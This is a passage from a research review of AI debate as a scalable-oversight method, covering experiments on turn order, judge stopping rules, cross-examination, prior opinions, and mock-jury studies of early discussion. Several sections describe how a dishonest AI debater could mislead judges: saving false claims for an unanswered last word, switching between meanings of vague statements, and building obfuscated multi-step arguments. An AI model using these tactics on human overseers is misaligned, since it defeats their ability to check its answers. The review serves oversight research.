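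In the same study, human judges answered 47 questions about science-fiction stories. The position of the answers made only a small difference when they had a debate to read, and a larger one when they had no help. Each person judged a question only once, so this compares different people rather than one person's verdicts on both answer orders, and the sample is small. Still, this direct evidence about people gives some reason to think that the layout of a simultaneous debate matters less to them than to the weaker AI judges.

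Experiments differ in what they swap. Khan and colleagues kept the debaters' texts and changed only the presentation. Kenton and colleagues exchanged the answers and then generated a new debate, so the content changed as well. In their transcripts, Alice always argued for the answer with the number 1 and always appeared first, so a judge that favoured Alice could be reacting to her name, the number or the position of her text. Kenton and colleagues found that judges often had a position bias, which was larger in debate than in the other procedures they tested. Using both orders made no significant difference to mean accuracy and slightly reduced its variance. They concluded that randomising the positions is enough and that running both orders is unnecessary.

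This advice is sound for estimating a procedure's average accuracy. It helps less when an individual verdict matters, because a coin toss may decide it. An AI judge can assess both versions, and if its verdicts conflict, the designer learns that the debate was too close for this judge to call. A person who reads the second version remembers the first, so each version needs its own human judge.

Averaging also cancels a position effect only if it is symmetrical. Suppose that accuracy would be $a$ without any position effect, that a good position adds $b$ to the honest debater's chance of winning, and that a bad one subtracts $c$. The average over both orders is

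$$\frac{(a+b)+(a-c)}{2} = a + \frac{b-c}{2},$$

which equals $a$ only if $b = c$. For the last word, there is a good reason to expect $c$ to be larger. A true claim would usually have survived a reply, so an honest debater gains little when the opponent can't answer. A liar gains more, because a reply might have exposed the lie. Suppose an honest debater wins 75% of debates in which each side can answer everything, 77% when they have the last word, and 65% when the liar has it. Alternating the order gives an average of 71%, so four points of accuracy are gone even though the design is perfectly balanced. These figures are invented, but an experimenter could measure the real ones by reporting accuracy separately for each order.

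Changing the layout of a simultaneous debate doesn't fix this problem, because the liar's final text goes unanswered in both versions. The texts can't be swapped when turns are sequential, so Carro and colleagues reran each debate with the other model going first. Each model then speaks second equally often, but the judge reads two different debates, so a different verdict may be due to the new arguments rather than the order.

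### How much the later rounds add

Order can have a large effect only if later turns can change the verdict. Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first experiments on this question in 2022. They tested debates between people on hard questions about long texts, first with one turn per side and then with a second turn for rebuttals. Judges could also look at the full text for 90 seconds. Neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023).

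They suggest several reasons. Judges may have learned more from skimming the text than from the debaters and so paid the debaters little attention. The judges also couldn't ask questions. And the debaters knew there would be at most one rebuttal, so they never had to defend a claim for long. This is the problem of the last word again, in which a dishonest debater who knows when the debate ends can save a false claim for the end.

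Longer debates have not helped AI judges much either. When Kenton and colleagues cut the number of rounds from three to one, accuracy did not change significantly. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions, and the AI judges did best after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate as the debates grew longer, but GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. This may be because it couldn't process the longer text well, not because it gave too much weight to the last argument.

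*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a similar result from 2026, with newer models and a different format. One AI system, the proposer, solves a problem, and another, the critic, agrees or disagrees with the solution. An AI judge then decides whether the solution is correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. The experimenters scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions. Adding a critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, and made no measurable difference in the other two. The experimenters attribute nearly all of the gain to the critic's opening message, and removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect.

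The critic always comes second in this format because it needs a solution to criticise. The benefit therefore came from one well-informed reply, and the same kind of reply might give a second speaker an unfair advantage when both debaters have an assigned answer. The benefit also depended on how the judge used the reply. In the two pairings without a gain, judges checked the solution far less often once there was a critic in the transcript, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of a claim to verify. Whatever the order of the speeches, a judge who can inspect the work can rely on her own checks if a debater misleads her, but she can't do this on questions that people are unable to check.

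These experiments don't show that rebuttals are useless. In the story questions, the debaters could show the judge verified quotations, and a good quotation often settles the question in the first round. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges did better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. On such questions, rebuttals can add little, and turn order has few chances to matter. The debaters were also models that had not been trained to debate. Kenton and colleagues note that training might teach them to use later rounds to expose an opponent's errors, and the number and order of turns could then matter much more.

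### When the judge can ask questions

Interactive debate gives the judge some control over what comes next. Khan and colleagues tested it with human judges on the 47 story questions. They recruited 30 people and kept 21 after a training period, chosen for how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts. The debates ran for three rounds between copies of GPT-4-Turbo that had read the story, which the judges had not. Judges chose the correct answer about 88% of the time in both static and interactive debates, compared with 78% in consultancy and 60% with no help.

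This is surprising, because a judge who can ask questions should be able to steer the debaters towards whatever she is unsure about. It also contrasts with Irving and Askell's informal trials, in which a silent judge misread the question and picked the liar. The reason may be that asking questions can't help much if the debater doesn't find the right passage. The honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, but had failed to address a judge's concern in only 5%. Interaction might help more on questions that judges are more likely to misunderstand.

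The experiment also offers a little evidence on early lock-in. None of the 16 judges surveyed during the preliminary rounds said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. But people don't always know when they made up their minds, and the judges rated their confidence only after they had seen everything, so there is no record of their earlier opinions to check these answers against.

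### When the judge decides to stop

Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to end the debate. Their debaters were people, most from New York University's debate team, and they used the same kind of story question. The judge began by stating how likely each answer was. The debaters then wrote their openings at the same time. After that, the judge, debater A and debater B took turns in that order. At every turn the judge updated the probabilities, which the debaters could see.

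Debater B therefore had the last word in any debate that went beyond the openings, but the experimenters assigned the answers at random, so B was as likely to be honest as dishonest. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the experimenters showed the judge the two texts of a round only when both were ready, to keep the judge from using writing time as a clue.

To discourage judges from asking for endless rounds, the experimenters scored them by

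$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops gets $-1$. Asking for more is worthwhile if the judge expects the next round to improve the first term by more than 0.05.

Suppose a well-calibrated judge is at 80%. If she stops now, her expected score is $-0.72$, ignoring penalties for earlier rounds. She thinks another round has a two-in-three chance of taking her to 90% and a one-in-three chance of dropping her to 60%. Her expected score would then be $-0.64$ before the penalty for that round, a gain of about 0.09, so she should continue. The actual debates between people were about this informative, with an average gain of 0.09 per round, so a typical extra round was slightly better than stopping.

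Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies, and debates were shorter, at 2.7 rounds against 4.0. Michael and colleagues attribute some of the errors to stopping too early. In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, they stopped after a single round, before either debater could respond to the other's opening. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and stopped at once, before anyone could challenge the new view. The first error resembles early lock-in, and the second looks more like recency, since the judge followed the latest argument.

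These percentages represent only about six and two debates, respectively, because an accuracy of 84% leaves about 25 wrong verdicts. They also cover only the debates that judges got wrong. If judges stopped after one round just as often in the debates they got right, stopping early was not a cause of error. To test this fairly, researchers would assign some judges to a rule that delays the verdict. Michael and colleagues propose such a rule, in which judges must wait for at least one more round after the openings and after any change of mind.

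Overconfidence is another reason to expect judges to stop too early, even if they follow the scoring rule perfectly. When judges in these debates were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. A judge who thinks she is 95% likely to be right expects little from another round, because she believes only 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain. If her true accuracy is 88%, 0.53 bits remain, almost twice as much.

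Letting the judge decide when to stop the debate has one advantage over a fixed number of rounds. The debaters don't know which turn will be the last, so a liar can't safely save a false claim for the end. Requiring the judge to wait for a reply after she changes her mind strengthens this protection, because any claim that wins her over will get at least one reply.

### Cross-examination

Ambiguity can also give an advantage to the debater who speaks later. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), after a series of debates between people at OpenAI, mostly about counterintuitive physics problems. Dishonest debaters could make a vague statement, wait to see how the honest debater attacked it, and then claim to have meant something else.

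Suppose a dishonest debater says that a bouncing ball "loses its energy" when it hits the ground. This is true for an instant if it means the energy of the ball's motion, but it supports the debater's answer only if it means all of the ball's energy, which is false. When the honest debater attacks one meaning, the liar switches to the other, and each reply sounds to the judge like a reasonable clarification. Asking for a definition straight away doesn't fully solve this, because the liar can see where the question is leading and the honest debater can't ask about every word in advance.

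Barnes and Christiano's remedy, cross-examination, depends on the fact that an AI debater can be restored to an earlier state. It would work as follows in this example:

1. The dishonest debater makes the statement about energy in the first round.
2. The debate continues, and by the third round the verdict depends on what "energy" meant.
3. The honest debater puts a question to a copy of the opponent that has seen the transcript only up to the first round.
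4. The copy has to say what the statement meant without knowing which meaning will turn out to be useful.
5. The honest debater shows the judge this answer, which the opponent can no longer adapt to the later arguments.

Cross-examination is unlikely to hurt a debater who meant one thing all along, because the copy should give the same answer as the original. A lying debater has to pick a meaning early and keep to it. Simultaneous turns hide the opponent's text for one round, whereas cross-examination hides from the copy everything that came after the statement in question.

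This is easy with a language model, since a developer only has to run it again on the first part of the transcript, but a human debater can't forget two rounds of argument. A teammate who has read only the opening could answer instead, but two honest people may understand the same sentence differently, so a contradiction between them would prove little. This makes cross-examination hard to study with human debaters, though human judges could use it with AI debaters. An experimenter would then need to ask several copies of the model the same question, because models can give different answers by chance. Kenton and colleagues list cross-examination among the procedures that future work could test.

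Cross-examination doesn't help with every dishonest strategy. In the same series of debates, Barnes found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument with many steps, where both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong but neither could say which step had failed. A copy from an earlier round wouldn't know either, so questioning it would expose no contradiction. Michael and colleagues did not find these obfuscated arguments a significant problem in their debates, where the debaters could back up their claims with passages from the story.

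## Opinions formed before the debate

Judges often have an opinion before the debate starts. They may know something about the topic, or know which answer the AI system gives when asked directly. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, could then keep them from learning much from the debate. So could automation bias, the tendency to assume a machine is right and pay too little attention to evidence against its answer. The two biases can combine if a judge adopts the AI's answer out of trust and then reads everything else as support for it.

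In most consultancy experiments the consultant is wrong half the time, so a judge who always trusts it does no better than chance. Judges are more tempted to trust an AI that is usually right, as a real judge would expect a capable system to be. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, therefore told their participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

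### Arguments for both sides after a first guess

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave an answer and a probability before any contact with the AI. Half then read a one-turn debate, with one AI-written argument for each answer. Everyone then chatted freely with the AI, an older OpenAI model called GPT-3.5, and gave a revised answer. The AI had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the experimenters asked it directly.

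*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, reports that people's accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they recorded an opinion. They would have done better by copying the AI, which was right 75% of the time. Participants who had read the debate reached 73%, which is not significantly below the AI's accuracy. Those who had not read it reached 69%, which is significantly below.

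The debate made people defer less to the AI. The odds they gave to the AI's direct answer rose about fivefold on average without the debate and about threefold with it. Someone who began undecided would therefore end up 83% confident in that answer without the debate and 74% confident with it. Participants who read the debate also did better on the questions that the AI got wrong. This is the experiment's most encouraging result for debate, but it comes from an exploratory analysis with only one such question per person, and the debate did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Participants also chatted with a single adviser after the debate, so the experiment doesn't show what the debate would have done alone.

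The AI's direct answer was wrong on 192 questions, and participants answered 72 of these correctly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the AI had supported the right answer during the chat. In another 40, participants caught the AI contradicting itself, worked out the answer by probing it in different ways, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent liar.

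A judge's earlier knowledge can also make an oversight method look better than it is. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, conversations averaged 4.5 turns when the final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. People who asked the chatbot nothing did best. Participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the chatbot when they didn't. The turn counts don't prove this, because hard questions probably also lead to longer conversations. If this explanation is right, the benefit would disappear once the AI knows everything the judge knows.

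### Research after seeing the AI's answer

For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions came from similar fields, with surgery in place of general medicine. For each question, participants followed the same steps:

1. They gave a first probability for each answer.
2. They read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, a stronger model, which was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half of the participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they research.
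3. They gave a second probability.
4. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using generative AI.
5. They gave a final probability.

The suggested questions didn't help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. The main experiment did not test any form of debate, because nobody argued against GPT-4's answer.

Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. Several said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. Confidence also rose among the 39 participants in the second wave of the experiment, who earned a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer.

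Some of this reasoning is sound. Suppose a judge gives the AI's answer a 75% chance of being right. She expects her research to turn up a contradiction 40% of the time if the answer is wrong and 5% of the time if it is right. She should raise her confidence to 83% if she finds no contradiction and lower it to 27% if she finds one. On questions where the AI is wrong, her confidence would therefore average about 60% after the research, down from 75%.

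This holds for any judge who knows how likely each finding is in either case. If $D$ stands for what her research turns up, her log-odds change by the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and

$$E\left[\log\frac{P(D\mid\text{AI right})}{P(D\mid\text{AI wrong})}\;\middle|\;\text{AI wrong}\right]\le 0.$$

On questions that the AI gets wrong, an ideal judge can't become more confident in the AI's answer on average. The participants did become more confident, so they made some mistake. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, in which people count anything that agrees with part of the AI's answer as support for its conclusion. Participants may instead have overestimated how likely 20 minutes of searching was to expose an error. Experts thought that only 39% of the suggested research questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer, so a search could easily miss the problem. There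 were also only twelve wrong answers, and the online material on some of them may have been unusually misleading.

A separate group of ten people did the same task using online research but no AI, and they were also right 73% of the time. This suggests that the AI's answer may not have added much, but the experimenters did not assign people to this group at random, and individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%.

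The experiment also does not show why people stuck to the AI's answer. Just before their research, they had read the answer and recorded how far they agreed with it. Either step could have influenced what they found.

### Debates before judges with strong beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested interactive debate on people with strong views about COVID-19. The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptical, believing that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

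The judges assessed claims from a set of 121. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The judges first recorded a verdict of true or false and a confidence from 0 to 100. They then went through three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant. They could ask questions in each round, and they gave a final verdict at the end. All debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o. Each procedure had 448 sessions. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the accuracy figures and the published rates at which judges changed their answers.

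| Judges and procedure | Right before | Right after | Wrong first answers that judges corrected | Right first answers that judges gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64% | 71% | 43% | 13% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63% | 56% | 42% | 36% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62% | 69% | 46% | 17% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59% | 64% | 49% | 25% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Sceptical judges were 4.7 points more accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. Debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges mainly because consultancy made them less accurate, not because they learned more from debate. Rahman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that debate helps mainstream judges most.

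Judges who began with a wrong answer corrected it about as often after consultancy as after debate, but fewer judges gave up a right answer after debate. An opposing debater seems to have helped judges keep right answers more than it helped them correct wrong ones.

In 223 consultancy sessions, the consultant argued against the judge's first answer, and the judge switched sides in about 60% of them. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance, but their figures suggest that judges gave way too easily. When the judge's first answer was correct and the consultant argued for the wrong one, about half of the judges abandoned the correct answer.

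In debates, judges were less likely to correct a wrong first answer if they were confident in it. They corrected it 62% of the time if their confidence was low (up to 40), 50% if it was moderate, and 33% if it was high (above 70). Carro and colleagues also found slightly larger gains among judges who began with low confidence, though the difference was not significant. We should expect some such pattern even without bias, since someone who is nearly certain needs stronger evidence to change sides.

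The comparison between debate and consultancy has a serious weakness. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 consultancy judges to judge the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful, which could be why they held on to right answers better.

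Sceptics' first answers were only two to four points less accurate than those of mainstream judges. Someone can think that the virus was man-made and still judge a specific claim about masks correctly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges whose general beliefs lead them to the wrong answer on the question being debated.

### Does recording an opinion create a bias?

In both the Recchia and the Rahman experiments, every judge recorded an opinion at the start. The experimenters needed these opinions to tell who corrected an error and who gave up a right answer. But committing to an answer may itself create some of the stubbornness that the first question is supposed to measure.

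Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2021) compared people's judgments with and without an early choice in *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*. In one task, participants saw sixteen numbers in a row and estimated their average. After the eighth number, a signal prompted them either to say whether the average so far was above or below 50 or to press a neutral key. In the other task, participants watched two bursts of moving dots and estimated their average direction, with either a choice or a neutral button press in between. The signal came after the first half of the evidence, so participants could not have treated that half differently in expectation of a choice.

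The analysis describes the final estimate $y$ as a weighted sum of the evidence from the two halves, $X_1$ and $X_2$, plus random error:

$$y = w_1X_1 + w_2X_2 + \varepsilon.$$

Making a choice lowered $w_2$, the weight given to later evidence. Pressing the neutral key did not, and the balance between early and late evidence reversed between the two conditions. Earlier work with the same tasks had also found that $w_2$ was larger when the later evidence agreed with the choice than when it went against it.

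In a debate, a general loss of sensitivity would make both debaters' later arguments less persuasive, while a preference for evidence that supports the judge's initial vote would hurt only the debater the judge voted against. If that debater is the honest one, the initial vote would help the dishonest debater.

However, judging dots and numbers is very different from judging arguments. Participants in these tasks also chose after seeing half of the evidence, whereas a debate judge usually records a first opinion before reading any of it. They had to pick a side, which may commit people more than giving a probability on a slider. In Wojciechowski and colleagues' criminal cases, giving a graded rating midway pushed participants further towards the later evidence, the opposite of what an early commitment would be expected to do.

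Plenty of evidence shows that people still learn after giving a first answer. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), participants answered, received advice from a person or an AI, and answered again. Their accuracy rose after both kinds of advice in all four datasets. But everyone in that comparison had given a first answer, so it doesn't show whether they would have learned more without one.

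Asking judges for their opinion first might even protect them against automation bias, because they think about the question before they see the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues mention delaying the AI's answer as one remedy for confirmation bias, and asking for an opinion first automatically creates that delay.

Some people may also leave a first answer unchanged only because moving the slider is a nuisance. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) checked for this in an experiment where people stated a belief, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise. Participants who were already nearly certain and received advice that agreed with them still spent a median of two seconds on the second decision before leaving the slider alone, so they hadn't simply clicked through. People who took longer after the advice were more likely to revise, but they may have taken longer because they were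 already reconsidering, so this doesn't show that making judges wait would change their minds.

### What a group without a first answer would show

To test whether asking judges for an opinion before the debate affects their final accuracy, an experimenter could ask a random half of them and let the other half start reading immediately. The experimenter wouldn't know which judges in the second group began with a wrong answer, but could still compare the two groups' final accuracy because random assignment makes the groups alike on average.

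The choice of questions matters a great deal here. Let $q$ be the share of judges who would begin with the right answer, $c$ the chance that a debate corrects a wrong one, and $h$ the chance that it overturns a right one. Then

$$\text{final accuracy} = q(1-h) + (1-q)\,c.$$

In the COVID-19 debates, $q$ was about 63%, $c$ about 45% and $h$ about 15%, which gives a final accuracy of 70%. Suppose that recording an opinion had made judges a quarter less likely to change their minds in either direction. If they had not recorded one, $c$ would have been 60%, $h$ 20% and final accuracy about 73%. Even such a strong effect on judges changes accuracy only slightly, because judges who change their minds less often make fewer new errors as well as fewer corrections. Detecting this difference reliably would take nearly 6,000 independent judgments in each group.

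The effect would be much easier to see on questions that most people get wrong at first. If only 20% of judges began with the right answer, the same assumptions would give a final accuracy of 53% for judges who recorded an opinion before the debate and 64% for those who did not. About 300 judgments per group would be enough to detect this difference. The experimenter could find suitable questions by first testing them on other people without a debate.

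If judges who record an opinion before the debate do worse on these questions, experiments that ask for one underestimate how much people can learn from a debate. If there is no difference, experimenters can keep asking for opinions beforehand. The effect could also vary by procedure. A single persuasive consultant led many mainstream judges to give up right answers, so some attachment to a first opinion might be an advantage in that setting.

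Such an experiment could also vary whether judges see the AI's own answer before the debate. Recchia and colleagues recommend that researchers consider showing it, to reproduce the trust that real judges may have in a capable system. An experimenter who tested all four combinations could separate the effect of knowing the AI's answer from the effect of having committed to one's own.

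## Mock-jury experiments on early discussion

In most American courts, jurors may not discuss the case, even with each other, until they have heard all the evidence, the closing arguments and the judge's instructions on the law. This ban is supposed to keep their minds open until then. *Civil Jury Trial Discussions in Colorado*, a law review article, traces it to English practice. The earliest jurors consulted each other freely and investigated cases themselves, but over several centuries jurors became listeners who talked only at the end.

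In a civil trial, the plaintiff, who is suing, always presents evidence before the defendant does. If the jurors discuss the case before the defendant's evidence, they have heard only the plaintiff's side and may settle on it together. To change sides later, a juror would have to contradict the rest of the jury as well as their own earlier opinion. A committee that reviewed Colorado's jury system in 1997 recorded the fear that a jury "could reach a decision and become intractable", or that a few jurors could dominate it. A panel of debate judges who talked after reading only side A's opening would run the same risk of early lock-in as a group.

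The same committee also recorded the arguments against the ban, that people need to talk to learn and that jurors will talk whether or not the court permits it. Arizona began allowing early discussion in civil trials in 1995, and a few other states followed. Jurors there may talk only in the jury room with everyone present, and they must not form a final opinion. Bregant (2009) weighed both sides in *Let's Give Them Something to Talk About* and recommended that other courts lift the ban too.

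Researchers can test the fear with mock juries, in which volunteers study a simulated trial and reach a verdict. Many juries can hear the same trial with only one feature changed, which real courts can't arrange. But a simulated trial usually has no correct verdict. These experiments can therefore show that early discussion changes how much weight jurors give some evidence, but they can't directly show that it makes verdicts less accurate.

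### Kerr and Jung's experiment

Norbert Kerr and Jiin Jung published the main experiment on early discussion in 2018. Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* summarises it with long extracts. The mock trial was an age-discrimination lawsuit, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Some juries could discuss the evidence briefly after the plaintiff's case and before the defendant's, while others could not discuss it until the final deliberation. Kerr and Jung also varied whether the strong evidence came early or late, and which side it helped.

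This second variation makes the experiment informative. Suppose early discussion had led to more plaintiff verdicts in a single version of the trial. The jurors might have committed themselves to the plaintiff's side, or they might have given extra weight to a defence case that happened to be poor. A weak defence is in effect late evidence for the plaintiff, just as a weak plaintiff's case is early evidence for the defendant.

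Kerr and Jung used trials in which the two sides' cases were about equally good. When both cases are strong, the early evidence favours the plaintiff and the late evidence favours the defendant. When both are weak, it is the other way round. The competing ideas about early discussion then predict different changes in the verdicts:

| If early discussion... | Both cases strong | Both cases weak |
|---|---|---|
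| has no effect on weighting | No change | No change |
| makes jurors commit to what they heard first | More plaintiff verdicts | More defence verdicts |
| makes jurors give more weight to what they hear afterwards | More defence verdicts | More plaintiff verdicts |

The results fit the last row. Among juries that had discussed the case halfway through, those that then heard a very weak defence case were much more likely to find for the plaintiff than those that heard a very strong one. This difference was not statistically significant among juries that had no early discussion. Overall, the rate of plaintiff verdicts differed by 26.5 percentage points between juries with and without early discussion.

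This figure does not show a general shift towards defendants, because giving more weight to a poor case hurts the side that presents it. *Civil Jury Trial Discussions in Colorado* suggests that defendants could benefit from early discussion, and JD Supra writes that juries paid more attention to the defence case. Juries did give the defence case more weight, but a defendant with weak evidence would be better off without early discussion.

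The effect can also disappear when researchers average over many trials. Suppose plaintiffs win half of all trials without early discussion, and early discussion cuts this to 35% when the defence is strong and raises it to 65% when the defence is weak. If the two kinds of trial are equally common, plaintiffs still win half of them, even though early discussion changes the result of at least 15 trials in every hundred. Kerr and Jung think this averaging is why earlier studies of real juries found no systematic change.

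Averaging could also hide the effect in debates. To see it, an experimenter would have to report results separately for strong and weak closing arguments, as well as for each speaking order.

### Why later evidence might count for more

Kerr and Jung's preferred explanation is that jurors treated the evidence from before the discussion as "already covered". They had discussed the plaintiff's case once and saw no need to go through it again, so they spent more of the final deliberation on the defence. This explanation doesn't require jurors to have forgotten the early evidence or changed their minds about it.

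Before the experiment, Kerr and Jung had also considered an explanation based on confidence. Jurors who have checked their understanding of the plaintiff's early evidence with others may feel sure of it and stop thinking about it. Later evidence that still seems unsettled may then dominate their thinking. Their confidence need not make the early evidence more persuasive, because jurors can be sure they understand a piece of evidence without giving it much weight.

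Attention is another possible explanation. Jurors who had discussed the case halfway through the trial said they paid more attention, but only to the evidence that followed the discussion. If they had absorbed that evidence better, we would expect them to remember it better, but Kerr and Jung found no significant effect of early discussion on memory. Jurors may have misjudged their own attention, or they may have listened more closely without doing measurably better on the memory test.

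Jurors who had not discussed the case early also said they understood its complicated statistical evidence better than those who had. Early discussion may have confused people who had understood the statistics, or it may have shown people that they had never understood them, in which case the jurors who had not talked were overconfident. A test with right and wrong answers would distinguish these explanations.

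Early discussion might also affect verdicts without any social influence. A discussion halfway through forces every juror to assess the evidence at that point, which in the belief-adjustment model leads to recency. It may work in the same way as the interim ratings in Wojciechowski and colleagues' criminal cases, which people gave alone and on paper. An experimenter could test this by adding a group of juries whose members privately rate the evidence at the halfway point but don't talk. If their verdicts shifted as much as those of the juries that talked, assessing the evidence midway would be enough to explain the result.

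These explanations also differ on when the bias arises. If jurors neglect the early evidence because they have "already covered" it, the bias arises during the final deliberation, and private ballots cast just before it should show little or no recency bias. If early discussion changes how jurors listen or update, the bias should already be present in those ballots. A panel of debate judges could avoid the bias by counting the votes cast before the final deliberation, but only in the first case.

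The experiment measured the net effect of early discussion on verdicts. Some jurors may well have committed themselves to the plaintiff during that discussion, while a stronger tendency to neglect the plaintiff's evidence hid the effect of this commitment. The result therefore shows only that commitment was not the stronger influence under these conditions.

### How far the result reaches

Kerr and Jung's juries had one brief discussion, exactly between the two cases. They expected the effect to shrink if the last discussion came closer to the start or the end of the trial. A simple model shows why. Let $t$ be the share of the evidence that comes before the discussion, and suppose that each later item counts $k$ times as much as each earlier one. The later evidence makes up a share $1-t$ of the total, but it receives more than that share of the weight. The excess is

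$$\frac{k(1-t)}{t+k(1-t)}-(1-t)=\frac{t(1-t)(k-1)}{t+k(1-t)}.$$

If later items count double ($k=2$), a discussion at the midpoint gives the later evidence 17 percentage points too much weight. The excess is 5 points if the discussion comes after a tenth of the evidence, 8 points if it comes after nine tenths, and zero if it comes before or after all the evidence. Kerr and Jung therefore tested early discussion close to the point where this kind of bias is largest.

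The length of the discussion should matter too. Kerr and Jung point out that jurors who had talked only briefly could hardly claim to have covered everything. A longer talk might therefore produce more recency than Kerr and Jung found, which would mean a larger $k$ in the model. Several discussions at regular intervals might do less harm, because no single one would divide the evidence into an old half and a new half, but nobody has compelling evidence for such a schedule.

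Another limit is that the experiment used evenly matched cases, where a small change in how jurors weigh the evidence can reverse the verdict. If one side's evidence is overwhelming, jurors could give the later half double weight and still reach the same verdict. Kerr and Jung also expected the size of the bias to depend on the relative strength of the two cases, including which side's was clearly better. In AI debates, procedure has the most influence on close questions, so the experiment is relevant to the debates that designers worry about most, but it probably exaggerates the effect on an average set of questions.

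Kerr and Jung see practically no evidence that more representative jurors, a live trial or real consequences would materially change the results of mock-jury experiments. Their defence concerns trials, however. Debates are usually much shorter, the judges can reread the text, and the two sides alternate turns instead of each presenting one long block. A panel that talks after the second of six turns has heard from both sides, so neither side's whole case is "already covered". Its members may still neglect the early turns, but this would favour whichever side had the better later turns.

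Mock juries don't always show recency, either. *The Atkins conundrum*, a study from the University of Alabama, divided 209 mock jurors into 40 juries, which had to decide whether a claimant had an intellectual disability. Courts in the United States may not sentence a person with such a disability to death. The study found a primacy effect for evidence about the claimant's IQ but none for evidence about how well he coped with everyday tasks. Perhaps a test score serves as an anchor more easily than a description of someone's life because it is a single number. The experiment did not vary when juries discussed the evidence, so the result doesn't contradict Kerr and Jung's. But it suggests that the kind of evidence can determine the direction of an order effect, even within one case.

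### How jurors come to share a leaning

Kerr and Jung did not find early lock-in, but other experiments have found effects that could lead to it. One is predecisional distortion, in which people who have not yet decided interpret new evidence as supporting whichever side they think is ahead. Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo demonstrated it with mock jurors in 2001. In experiments of this kind, participants read the evidence one item at a time. After each item, they rate which side it favours and say which side is ahead overall. The experimenter compares their ratings with those of people who judged the same items without a developing preference.

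For example, suppose neutral readers rate a piece of testimony 5 on a scale from 1 (strongly for the defendant) to 9 (strongly for the plaintiff). If jurors who lean towards the plaintiff rate it 5.5 and those who lean towards the defendant rate it 4.5, each group has distorted it by half a point. *Diverging Decisions?* (Burd, Hans and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on this distortion. Mock jurors distorted evidence in both civil and criminal cases, even after being warned not to, and were more likely to do so when they felt more confident about the side that was ahead. Ambiguous evidence is especially prone to distortion.

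Distortion could make early discussion dangerous by giving everyone the same leaning. Suppose that after the plaintiff's case four of six jurors lean towards the plaintiff and two towards the defendant. If everyone distorts the next item by half a point, the average shift is only

$$\frac{4(0.5)-2(0.5)}{6}\approx 0.17$$

points towards the plaintiff, because the errors partly cancel. If the six jurors now talk and the majority wins over the other two, all of them distort the next item in the same direction, and the average shift is 0.5. No individual has become more biased, but the jury's bias has tripled.

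Kerr and Jung's results suggest that this didn't happen in their trial, or that the tendency to neglect covered evidence outweighed it. A discussion halfway through may not produce agreement. Jurors who hear each other's readings of the same testimony might become less sure of their own, which would reduce distortion. Experimenters studying distortion also repeatedly ask each juror which side is ahead. Answering may itself strengthen the juror's leaning, so jurors who aren't asked might distort less. Similarly, in the number and dot tasks of Talluri and colleagues, making a choice halfway through lowered the weight participants gave to later evidence.

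Jurors can also develop a leaning because one side's evidence is easier to follow. In Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model of jury decisions, jurors arrange the evidence into a narrative as they hear it, then choose the verdict that fits the narrative best. In 1988 they tested this with a murder case, presenting each side's evidence either in story order, which followed the events as they happened, or witness by witness, which put parts of the story out of sequence. When only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, 78% of mock jurors voted guilty, compared with 31% when only the defence's was.

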